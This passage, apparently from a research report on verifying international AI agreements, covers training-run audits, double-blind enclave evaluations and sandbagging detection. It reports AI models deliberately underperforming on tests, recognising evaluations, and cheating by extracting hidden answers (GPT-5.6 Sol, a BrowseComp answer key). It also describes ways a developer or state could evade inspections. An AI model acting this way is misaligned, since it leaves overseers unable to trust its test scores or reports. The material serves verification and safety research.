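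One difficulty is making sure that the reviewer always sees all the relevant code. The hashes would help with training code. If the auditor uses a file to recompute a segment of the training run and gives the reviewer the same file, the reviewer has read the code that produced the model. This check would not work for a research project that never led to a declared training run.

The reviewing system must also be competent and hard to trick, and it must not sabotage the check. Both states would have to trust the same system on these points, although each would suspect a model supplied by the other. Scher reports no trial of a reviewer for this purpose, so its rates of missed violations and false alarms are unknown. After a false alarm, a developer could show that it had complied most quickly by letting people read the code.

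The reviewer would also need to know which methods are old. Companies keep many of their best techniques secret, so an unpublished method could date from before the agreement. Scher mentions a signed ledger of software code that inspectors could audit later. If developers entered hashes of all their code on the day the agreement began, they could later prove that they already had a technique, and the reviewer could confirm this without disclosing the technique.

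Even a one-line report reveals some information. If the reviewer announced that a company had found a new training algorithm, the rival's intelligence agencies would know which company to target. That would still leak much less than giving inspectors direct access to the company's records, since they might then read the code themselves.

### Runs that nobody declared

Even with a perfect audit, the inspecting state could confirm that a declared model came from the declared data, code and computing, but not whether the developer had trained another model and kept no records of it or withheld them. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy of declarations and the absence of undeclared work as separate goals. They divide the second goal into ruling out unexplained work at known data centres and ruling out work at hidden ones.

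At a known data centre, inspectors could subtract the chip time used by audited runs from the total available, as with Lantern 3, and rule out another large run if little was left. A small remainder could still be enough for a good deal of research, as in the 1% forgery example.

Shavit's full design adds evidence from the chips. Software built into each chip would save a hash of the model weights in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask their owners for the training records behind each hash. An undeclared run would leave hashes that the owner could not account for with any records.

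Shavit estimated how many chips inspectors would need to check in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, they would need to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

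Efficiency gains would soon make this estimate too low. The number of checks needed is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the training run. If algorithmic progress cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of six each year, inspectors would have to check about six times as many chips each year to catch a model with that capability. The agency would need about 1,400 inspectors after one year and more than 8,000 after two, unless it gave up on finding models at that level. Efficiency gains cause the same problem for the compute threshold.

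Sampling would not help with chips that the inspectors didn't know about. Many older chips also lack the security features that Shavit's system needs. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips are untraced, which suggests that a secret project could have many chips to use.

Audits would still hinder such a project. Scher expects that a state that discovered a better method on a small hidden cluster would want to use it on its large, monitored clusters, where a reviewer could notice it. But if efficiency improved enough for the hidden cluster to handle the final training run too, the method would never have to appear in any record an auditor could ask for.

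## Testing a secret model with secret questions

A capability evaluation reveals less than an audit of training records, because the inspecting state may need to see only a score. But CAISI and AISI could run their full set of tests on Chinese models only after the developers had published the weights. If a developer keeps its weights secret and a tester keeps its questions secret, they need to run the test somewhere neither can see inside. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "double-blind" test of this kind on one of its own models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

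### Why both sides keep secrets

A tester who uses a company's online service has to send it the questions as plain text. If the company stores them, they may end up in the training data for its next model, perhaps by accident, and inflate that model's scores. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong signs of such leaks for about half of the 31 models it examined. Testers cannot check a company's promise to keep no logs. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of ARC-AGI, a well-known set of reasoning puzzles. Its makers tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept their fully private set away from the company's servers. Government testers have another reason for secrecy, since questions about weapons or cyberattacks may contain dangerous information.

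Developers worry that someone will steal their weights, which are expensive to produce. Trask and colleagues know of no outside tester that has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark.

Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, which they define as one where each side needs to know something the other wants to hide. A tester needs to know which version of a model it is testing. A developer wants assurance that the tester is staying within agreed limits, which is easiest to get by watching the test.

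They also argue for keeping the test methods secret, and compare AI developers with Volkswagen. The carmaker's software recognised official emissions tests from the steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure, and then changed how the engine behaved. Volkswagen could write that software because it knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer could cheat more easily, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and still controls the model.

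There is also a case for telling the developer how its model is tested. After an outside group tested an Anthropic model, the company concluded that it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give most of this help by providing better access and more information about the model. Their argument is stronger between rival states, because the inspecting state would have little reason to trust the developer's advice on how to test.

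### How an enclave keeps the two apart

The pilot used a secure enclave, a part of a chip that encrypts the data it processes so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into every chip, and the chip uses them to make a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a second, temporary key to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. This key disappears when the enclave stops.

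Encryption would not protect the questions if the software inside the enclave sent them to the developer. Testers therefore rely on attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of exactly which software it is running. Each layer of software hashes the next before starting it, and the chip signs the resulting list of hashes. The tester compares this list with the hashes it expects. Ideally, anyone can build the same software from its public source code and get the same hashes, so the tester knows which code they correspond to. The tester also supplies a fresh random number to include in the statement, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.

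Trask and colleagues explain the principle with a classic puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires could start an enclave with a short public program that accepts two balances, reports who has more and deletes everything. Both would read the program and check the attestation before sending their figures.

A model test is harder to arrange because the programs may contain trade secrets as well. The developer might not want to show how it runs its model, and the tester might not want to show how it marks the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code. A checking tool then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data out.

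A double-blind test has six steps:

1. The two sides agree to a test, and one of them rents a machine and launches the enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or questions to practise with.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The tester uploads the questions and the code for the test.
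5. Each side reviews the other's code, including the report on any blacked-out parts, and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the approved code and releases the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand.

*TRUCE* (2024) described a way for a developer and a benchmark's owner to each encrypt their files so that only the enclave can open them.

### From five biology questions to Gemini

The first trial of the method also took place in 2024. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports that the non-profit worked with staff from Anthropic and the British AISI. They used an Nvidia H100 and PySyft, OpenMined's open-source program for managing uploads and approvals. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and the questions came from the public CAMEL Biology collection. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports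 that the test ran in under two hours. Anthropic could read AISI's test code but not the questions. AISI could not obtain the weights, though Bucknall and colleagues point out that it could see the model's architecture.

OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial did not reach the central goal of two organisations protecting real secrets. The trial used only five rows of the biology data, and both the model and the data were already public, so neither side would have lost anything if the enclave had failed.

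In the 2026 pilot, both sides had secrets to protect. Google DeepMind supplied the secret weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions, which no model had processed before, came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit group, encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and marked them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own private questions, which were written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

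The pilot ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and one 80-gigabyte H100. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but they take this figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and report no measurement of their own. They think legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than the encryption. The pilot is evidence that organisations will entrust real secrets to an enclave, but it doesn't show how safe Gemini is because Trask and colleagues published no scores.

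### What the testers took on trust

Trask and colleagues admit several gaps in the pilot. Gemini depends on some proprietary code, and Google judged that replacing it with open-source components would take too much engineering work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or confine it to the approved list, but knowingly went ahead. A dishonest developer could have used the hidden code to copy the questions.

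Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the hashes testers should expect. But outsiders cannot rebuild the exact files, because Google builds them with private signing keys. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running the version Google had named, but it could not build that version itself to check what was in it.

The pilot also relied on Google's own service to verify and sign the attestation. Google developed the model, ran the data centre, supplied the operating system and vouched for the result. The usual argument for enclaves is that the operator and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to cheat. In the pilot, a false signature from Google might have been enough, so AVERI had to trust Google more than that argument assumes. This may be acceptable when a company invites friendly testers, but two hostile governments would need these weaknesses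 fixed before they used the method. Trask and colleagues intend to fix them in later work.

Using a single chip limits the size of the model. At one byte per parameter, an H100 can hold at most 80 billion parameters. Lantern 3, the imagined model with 200 billion, would need at least three H100s, and a model with 2 trillion would need at least 25. Models also need extra memory while they run. With several chips, the chips would have to encrypt the data they exchange, and the testers would have to check an attestation for each chip.

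Nvidia's enclaves worked only on single chips when Scher and his colleague Lisa Thiergart wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* in November 2024. Petrie and colleagues reported in 2025 that Nvidia had suggested it would remove this limit in its next generation. Trask and colleagues say their next step is a test across many machines.

### Choosing a chip and a building

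Suppose the United States and China wanted to test each other's models in this way. The scheme depends on Intel's and Nvidia's secret numbers and certification keys, and both companies are American. A Chinese official would have to consider that the US government might obtain those keys, vouch for a fake enclave and read the weights that a Chinese developer uploaded to it. If China made the chips, American officials would have the same worry.

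Neither state can read all the software for itself, because the lowest layers inside the processor are closed-source. Trask and colleagues take some comfort in these layers being identical for every customer, which means a data centre's operator cannot alter them to spy on one victim. That should reassure a bank, but a government may suspect that its rival has put the same back door in every chip.

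The machine's location also matters, because enclaves cannot withstand collusion between the chip manufacturer and the data centre operator. If the American chips were in an American data centre, one government might be able to put pressure on both. Collusion is much less of a concern in a Chinese data centre, since the operator would need the American manufacturer's help to read the American questions and would be unlikely to get it, given their opposite interests. The Chinese weights would also never leave the country.

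But the Chinese operator would then physically possess the chip. It could take the machine to a laboratory, attach probes and try to extract the private key. If it succeeded, it could forge an attestation, read the questions and report whatever score it liked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that Nvidia did not design its enclaves to resist advanced physical attacks, and that AI chips had not been tested enough in the real world for anyone to be confident in their security. MIRI's *Summary* of that work, from March 2026, still warns that existing chips may not be secure against a state with large resources.

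The monitoring processor that Petrie and colleagues propose could take the place of a neutral inspector, who they think would be extremely difficult to find among states that distrust each other. They would seal the processor and the AI chip together in an enclosure that detects tampering. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys, and could also disable the chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses. All parties could read the full design and would monitor the supply chain. Petrie and colleagues admit that early versions may have to compromise on security.

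Until such chips exist, a jointly guarded site would solve part of the problem. Guards and cameras from both countries could stop either side from attaching probes to the machine. They could not detect a back door installed at the factory, but a back door would have no easy way to send data out of a building with no outside connection. The developer would have to let its weights leave its premises, and both states would have to agree on a location.

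A guarded site would also allow more thorough tests. Some testers want to train the model further or study its internal calculations, and they may not know which tests they need until they see the first results. This is awkward in an enclave, where both sides must approve the code before it runs. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors at a guarded site could have much freer access. The developer would then rely more on guards and less on encryption to protect its secrets.

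The two states would also have to decide what leaves the enclave. AVERI saw Gemini's complete answers, but a developer might refuse to give a rival thousands of answers to difficult questions, because the rival could use them for distillation. The enclave could release only the final score if software marked the answers inside it. Marking by software should work for a hacking exercise, where the model either finds a hidden password or does not. It works less well for judging whether advice about a disease is dangerous, since software may make mistakes that an expert would notice.

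A developer could also delay indefinitely by refusing to approve the code. Beers and Toner point out that in OpenMined's deployments so far, the system's owner could reject any question. They suggest that national laws could require companies to accept important research. An agreement between states would have to specify which tests a developer must accept.

### Proving which model took the test

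A reliable score is of little use if the developer submitted the wrong model. Trask and colleagues cite a study which found that one leading company had tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best. A state that wanted to look weak could submit its worst. Beers and Toner write that OpenMined's later systems might prevent tricks such as swapping an audited model for an unaudited one.

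Inspectors could detect a swapped model by comparing hashes. During the test, the enclave hashes the weights and the code that runs them, and the chip signs the result. If the developer's public service also runs in an enclave, its chips can provide a second hash. An audited training run can provide a third, from the last saved copy of the model. If the three hashes of the weights match, the developer trained, tested and released the same model. Scher and Thiergart considered this solved in principle in 2024 and expected it to need one to four more years of work, though they were unsure whether existing chips would be secure enough.

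Any change to the weights changes the hash, so every update would require a new test. Companies often keep improving a model between outside testing and release. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a tamper-proof record of changes, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. But a small amount of further training can make a model much more capable, so the agreement would need to define "slightly" carefully.

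Testers may also want a model without its usual safeguards, as CAISI did. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers have such versions but do not sell them. An unguarded model's hash would not match the public model's, so the developer would have to show how the two were related. The comparison should also cover the tools and running time that the public service allows, since both affect the scores.

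If hashes are unavailable, inspectors can repeat some of the questions on the developer's public service and see whether the scores are similar. This takes far fewer resources, but it exposes those questions to the developer and works only for models that outsiders can use.

None of these methods can prove that the developer has no stronger model. An agreement could require all declared chips to run only tested models, and use enclaves to enforce this. The hardware that Petrie and colleagues propose could also confirm that nobody had trained a model above a compute threshold on a given set of chips. It could test a model at intervals during training and stop the run if a score went too high, which would give the developer less opportunity to substitute another model. A state could avoid all these checks by using undeclared chips.

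Intelligence agencies could look for signs that such a model is in use. Scher and Thiergart think that a much more capable model might become visible through its effects on a country's economy or armed forces. They expect its use for AI research or cyber operations to be harder to detect, and these are two of the uses a rival would most want to know about.

### Checking a claim with fewer tests

Evaluations can be expensive for the inspecting state, especially if an expert has to mark each answer. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, September 2026) showed how an inspector could make the developer do most of the work without having to trust it.

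Suppose a developer claims its model solves 40% of a large family of tasks, and inspectors want to detect whether the true rate differs by a gap g of 2 percentage points (g = 0.02). If they test the model on n randomly chosen tasks, the typical error in their estimate is √(0.4 × 0.6/n). With 2,500 tasks the error is about 0.01, half the gap, which is small enough to detect most false claims. The number of tasks needed grows in proportion to 1/g², and 1/0.02² is 2,500.

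In the simplest version of the interactive proof, the two sides first fix the model and choose 2,500 tasks at random. The developer runs the model on all of them and gives the inspectors a list of which ones it solved. The inspectors check that the list agrees with the claim of 40%. They then evaluate the model themselves on about 50 tasks, without telling the developer in advance which ones.

If the true rate on the 2,500 tasks is 42% and the list shows 40%, at least 50 entries must be false. Each check has at least a 2% chance of finding a false entry, so the number of checks the inspectors need is proportional to 1/g, which is 50 here. The same calculation applies to forged segments in a training record. Fifty checks would find a false entry about 64% of the time, and 150 would find one about 95% of the time. The figures of 2,500 and 50 therefore show how the work grows as the gap narrows,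 but they aren't exact test counts for a given level of confidence.

If an expert needs 15 minutes to judge each answer, judging 50 answers instead of 2,500 takes 12.5 hours instead of 625. Larger lies take fewer checks to catch. If Lantern 3 could solve 60% of the tasks and its developer claimed 40%, at least a fifth of the list would be false, and 15 checks would expose the lie 96% of the time. This assumes that the model doesn't deliberately underperform when the inspectors run it.

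Couteau and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better. Under any protocol, the inspectors need on the order of 1/g evaluations, and the two sides together need on the order of 1/g². Their full protocol needs about the same number of evaluations as the simple version but sends less data.

The method does not suit secret questions, because the developer has to see all 2,500 tasks to produce the list. Couteau and colleagues assume that the model does not change after the tasks are chosen, so the developer cannot train on them in time to affect the result. An enclave could enforce this by checking that the weights used in the inspectors' 50 evaluations match the hash the developer declared at the start. But the developer could still train its next model on the tasks, so the inspectors could not safely reuse them.

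A public program could generate new tasks each time, using a lottery result to select them. The developer would then run the model on all 2,500 tasks once, and any number of states could each check about 50. If the inspectors wanted real-life tasks instead, they would have to collect all 2,500 themselves but would still evaluate only about 50. Generated tasks take less work to produce, but a model's score on them may not carry over to real ones.

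The two sides must also agree on what counts as a correct answer. If their markers disagree on a share κ of the answers, the usable gap shrinks from g to g − 2κ. With a gap of 0.02 and disagreement on 0.5% of answers, the usable gap is 0.01. The developer then needs about 10,000 evaluations and the inspectors about 200, again ignoring constants. If the markers disagree on 1%, the usable gap is zero and the protocol cannot distinguish an honest developer from a dishonest one. American and Chinese experts would probably disagree on whether an answer was harmful far more often than that, so rivals would do better to start with tasks that a computer can mark.

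## Tests that understate what a model can do

An enclave can prove which model was tested, but not that the score shows everything the model can do. Suppose inspectors run Cybench on Lantern 3 and get the 40% that its developer declared, although the model could solve 60% of the exercises. The developer may have trained it to do badly, or the model may be deliberately underperforming without the developer's knowledge. The inspectors may have chosen poor prompts or given it too little time. The model may also have recognised the test and behaved differently than it would in ordinary use.

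Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, whether the developer designed the model to do so or the model does it on its own. All four causes produce the same 40%, but they call for different responses. A developer that hid the ability has probably broken the agreement, while poor prompts are the inspectors' own fault. The causes also overlap, since a model that deliberately underperforms only on tests must be able to tell when it is being tested.

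Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer may also try to remove a dangerous ability from a model but only suppress it. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of the training of its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that instead tried to remove such knowledge after training could, in good faith, report a low score that understated what its model can do.

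### An auditing game with five models

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit FAR.AI, tested whether auditors could tell a sandbagging model from one that was simply weak. They set up a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models and chose the tests, which included science questions, programming and hacking exercises. It trained two of the models to score well below their true ability, Cedar on many tests and Oak only on the hacking exercises. The other three did not sandbag, though the red team gave two of them odd habits to confuse the auditors. Maple, for example, sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while it reasoned.

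The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It had better access than most foreign inspectors could expect. It held the weights, could change anything in the prompts and could compare each model with a small model it knew was honest. In the first phase it had 160 working hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in their internal calculations. In the second phase it had another 80 hours and could also retrain the models. To win, it had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for Cedar and Oak, and at 50% or less for the honest models.

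| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate, first phase | Blue team's estimate, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. At first it suspected every model except Cedar, the only one it recommended for release. Someone tossing a coin for each model would do that badly about one time in five, so the team was not necessarily worse than guessing, but 160 hours of work had not made it noticeably better. The team's estimates may also be more extreme than its real opinions, because the rules rewarded confidence.

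Reading the answers failed partly because the auditors expected to find deception. Yew, the small comparison model, had been padded with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked much larger than it was. The auditors therefore expected more of it and became suspicious when it kept repeating commands that had already failed. An AI tool that helped to read the answers flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on science questions as suspiciously close to half. In a real inspection, the inspecting state could easily make similar mistakes because it would already suspect the other side of cheating.

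Changing the prompts was no more reliable. The blue team expected a sandbagging model to improve sharply when given the right prompt, but honest models also improved, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task, and some gained more than Cedar. In an easier trial game, where the red team made little effort to mislead, the same kinds of checks detected one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms. These checks may therefore be good enough to catch a careless developer.

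Retraining worked much better. The blue team took one correct answer from a stronger model, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly and then retested it. Cedar's scores rose sharply, especially on the tests where it had hidden the most ability. But the team ran out of time before it could retrain Oak on a hacking exercise. It trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in hacking and lowered its estimate of the chance that Oak was underperforming on purpose from 93% to 49%. Better access thus led the team to clear a model it had correctly suspected. When Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on a single hacking solution, its score rose by 35 percentage points.

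Honest models can also improve after retraining. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it, and the comparison model gained 10 points on a reasoning test. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. They recommend that developers retrain models before testing them for dangerous abilities, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

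The game is a small experiment, with ten models across the two rounds and a single team of auditors at a time. It most closely resembles the case of a dishonest developer, because the red team trained Cedar and Oak to underperform. A model that deliberately underperformed without being trained to might be easier to catch if it wrote out its reasoning, and harder to catch if it resisted retraining. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably could not sandbag undetected unless somebody trained them to, but offer no strong assurance of this.

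### Models that recognise a test

If a model could tell inspections from ordinary work, it could hold back only during inspections. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell the difference. The team, from the research programme LASR Labs and AISI, collected 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether anyone would suffer if the answer were subtly wrong. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing gives 50%.

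The models scored between 76% and 89%, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones, so the problem is likely to grow. But Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show whether a model would think of the question by itself or act on the answer. The method also assumes that the model answers honestly.

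Developers count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each new model, and the card for Claude Opus 4.7 puts the figure at about 9% of transcripts in one test of the model's behaviour, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). The next version, Opus 4.8, mentioned it more often, thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8*, although one set of results showed the opposite and Anthropic thought those results were wrong. These counts are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

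The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in Opus 4.6 and found that the model became modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions, though most other results hardly changed, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an opinion on a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the test.

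Nearly all of this concerns how well a model behaves, and a model that behaves better when observed isn't necessarily hiding a skill. Recognizing a test can even raise a model's score. When Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, the model guessed which test it was taking and found the answer key.

Between states, the bigger worry is that a developer could exploit a model's ability to recognise tests. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, much as Volkswagen's software did in emissions tests. A newer model would need less help to recognise a test. Inspectors could make their tests look more like ordinary work, but Li and colleagues found that three leading models judged most of the tests in their study to be tests, including programming tasks based on real software.

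### How testing conditions change the score

A model can also score low when it is not underperforming on purpose. In one set of tests described in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the instances of a common type of memory flaw in software. Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better way of organising its work, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

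That model is old, and the gap may have narrowed. Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might train later models to use tools and work through long tasks by themselves, leaving testers less to add. But results still depend on the testing method. Li and colleagues found in 2026 that questions which brought out one model's ability to recognise tests could leave another scoring barely better than guessing. Using the same questions for every model lowered some results by up to eight percentage points. An inspecting state that gave every rival model identical prompts to be fair could therefore rank them wrongly.

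How testers mark the results can matter even more. In June, METR, an organisation that tests leading models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

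GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, its early submissions included code that revealed what the hidden checks required. METR's estimate of the model's ability therefore depended on how METR counted these attempts.

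| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Suppose an agreement banned models with a time horizon above 50 hours. Under METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would comply even at the top of the confidence interval. If the inspectors left out the cheating attempts, their best estimate would be over the limit, but the interval would be too wide to establish whether the model complied. If they counted the attempts as successes, the estimate would be more than five times the limit. The inspected state would argue for the first rule and its rival for the last, so an agreement would have to settle the scoring rules before anyone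 saw a score.

None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting an attempt as a failure because the model cheated can understate its ability, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Some kinds of cheating also take skill, and an agreement that limited hacking ability should presumably count a model's success in breaking into its own test.

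METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI shared. A foreign inspector could use the trend in the same way, but would have less reason than METR to trust scores from the developer it was inspecting.

### Why tests cannot set an upper limit

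Barnett and Thiergart argue that results like these reflect a permanent weakness of testing. Tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper one. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, it can break into that kind of computer, but a failure shows only that it failed with the tools, prompts and effort the testers used. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has brought out everything a model can do. Someone may later get the model to succeed with a better method or a little more training. A model that has most of the skills needed for an attack might also pick up the rest from instructions in its prompt.

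If an agreement set a limit of 50% and inspectors found that Lantern 3 solved 60% of the exercises, they would know it had broken the limit. If they found that it solved 40%, they still wouldn't know whether it could solve more than 50%.

The auditing game strongly supports this argument. The blue team had the model weights and 240 hours in total, yet it still cleared a model that was sandbagging. Oak is an even better example. The red team knew how to restore the ability it had hidden, and it measured that Oak could score 13 percentage points higher on the hacking exercises. A single training example raised the score by 35 points. Some of that gain may have come from learning the test's format, but the red team seems to have underestimated what Oak could do.

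METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that inspectors may still be able to rule out abilities far beyond a model's test results, even if they cannot rule out abilities slightly beyond them. METR combined its tests with other evidence and judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, an ability far beyond anything it had shown.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that, for misuse, if testers are better than any attacker at getting dangerous work out of a model and still fail, attackers should fail too. They think testers could probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a foreign state. An inspector of a rival's model faces an even harder opponent, because the state that might misuse the model also built it. Its engineers know how they trained the model and can spend years learning to use it, while the inspectors may have a few weeks.

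Barnett and Thiergart recommend setting limits well below the level of real danger. If inspectors are worried about models that can solve 60% of the exercises, they might require a developer to stop and explain at 40%. This margin would allow for modest testing errors but also delay some harmless models. Nobody knows how large the margin should be, and no sensible margin would have covered GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 100%.

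### What a state gains by hiding ability

Companies have a commercial incentive not to make their models look weak. A company might still want to hide a dangerous skill from its regulator, because a high score could lead to delays or extra safeguards, but it would want to advertise the model's other skills.

A state under a limit is in the opposite position. If Lantern 3 can solve 60% of the exercises and the limit is 50%, a false score of 40% lets the state keep a forbidden model while its rival stays within the agreement. The state doesn't need to sell the model, since it could give the full version to its intelligence services. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore assumes that attempts to defeat verification will come from well-resourced governments. One of the three threats that Scher's mechanisms have to meet is secret state projects run by people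 who are highly competent at security.

A government could also prepare for an inspection more thoroughly than the red team did. It could try every published detection method on its own model before handing it over, and order everyone involved to keep quiet. Current results on sandbagging therefore probably make the inspectors' job look easier than it would be.

Hiding ability still carries risks for the state. Any engineer involved in the extra training could become a whistleblower. If the agreement also allowed audits of training records, the developer would have to leave that training out of its declaration, and the final weights would then not match the last declared copy. An audit could therefore expose sandbagging by the developer even if every test missed it. Audits would help less if the model had learned to underperform on tests from training that the developer honestly declared.

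### Retraining the model during the test

Retraining worked in the auditing game, which suggests a way around the problem. An agreement could allow inspectors to retrain a model before they test it, and apply the limit to the score after retraining. Inspectors would not have to prove that anyone had hidden anything. An honest model's score rising above the limit would no longer be a false alarm, because its owner could retrain it the same way after the inspectors left.

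Inspectors would need tasks that a model could not solve by copying the training example. One test in the auditing game was tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always made the same moves, and most of the models became almost perfect after seeing a single game. They could win by repeating the moves in that game, so their results did not measure how well they could play.

Inspectors would also need examples of every kind of task the agreement covered. Training Cedar on one test improved its results on most others, but Oak, which hid a single ability, improved only when the training example came from the test of that ability. An agreement on cyber and biological weapons would require correct solutions in both fields, and probably in several branches of each. The blue team could use up to sixteen examples per test, which it got from a more capable Claude model. An inspecting state whose own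 models were weaker than its rival's would have to ask human experts to write the examples.

For some abilities, nobody could write the training examples. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers cannot train a model on types of software flaw that no person has discovered. Taylor and colleagues expect similar trouble with open-ended work such as research, where experts may not agree on a perfect answer. They also warn that examples from another model could disrupt a reasoning model's thinking and lower its score.

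Inspectors could instead use reinforcement learning, which only requires them to recognise a good answer, not write one. But if a model fails every time, there is nothing to reward. A model might also perform well when it suspected it was in training and keep holding back elsewhere. Nobody has properly tested whether models can sustain this strategy, and Taylor and colleagues caution that real sandbagging may be harder to remove than the kind they created.

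Retraining a model takes much more access than asking it questions. The inspectors need to hold the weights or control the machine that does the training. If the developer did the retraining, it could skip the work and return the same model. In an enclave, the developer would have to approve a program that changes its model using examples the developer cannot see. It would probably insist that the enclave delete the retrained copy afterwards, since the inspectors might have made the model better at hacking.

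Retraining a model would also require a larger machine than running it. As a rule of thumb, ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Lantern 3, with 200 billion parameters, would need at least 40 H100s for retraining, though three could run it. Methods that train only a small addition to the model need far fewer.

Barnett and Thiergart would go further and give auditors everything the developer has, including the base model, versions without safety training and the best available software for letting the model act by itself. Even this would not help if the developer had submitted a weaker model instead of its best one.

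CAISI could already retrain its copy of GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai, but a Chinese agency would need OpenAI's cooperation to do the same with GPT-5.6 Sol.

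## Inspecting model weights

Inspectors with the access needed to retrain a model can also study its weights directly. The weights are billions of numbers arranged in tables and stored in files. Barnett puts the total file size at around 1 terabyte for the best open-weight models. That fits on a portable drive and could be copied in under 15 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

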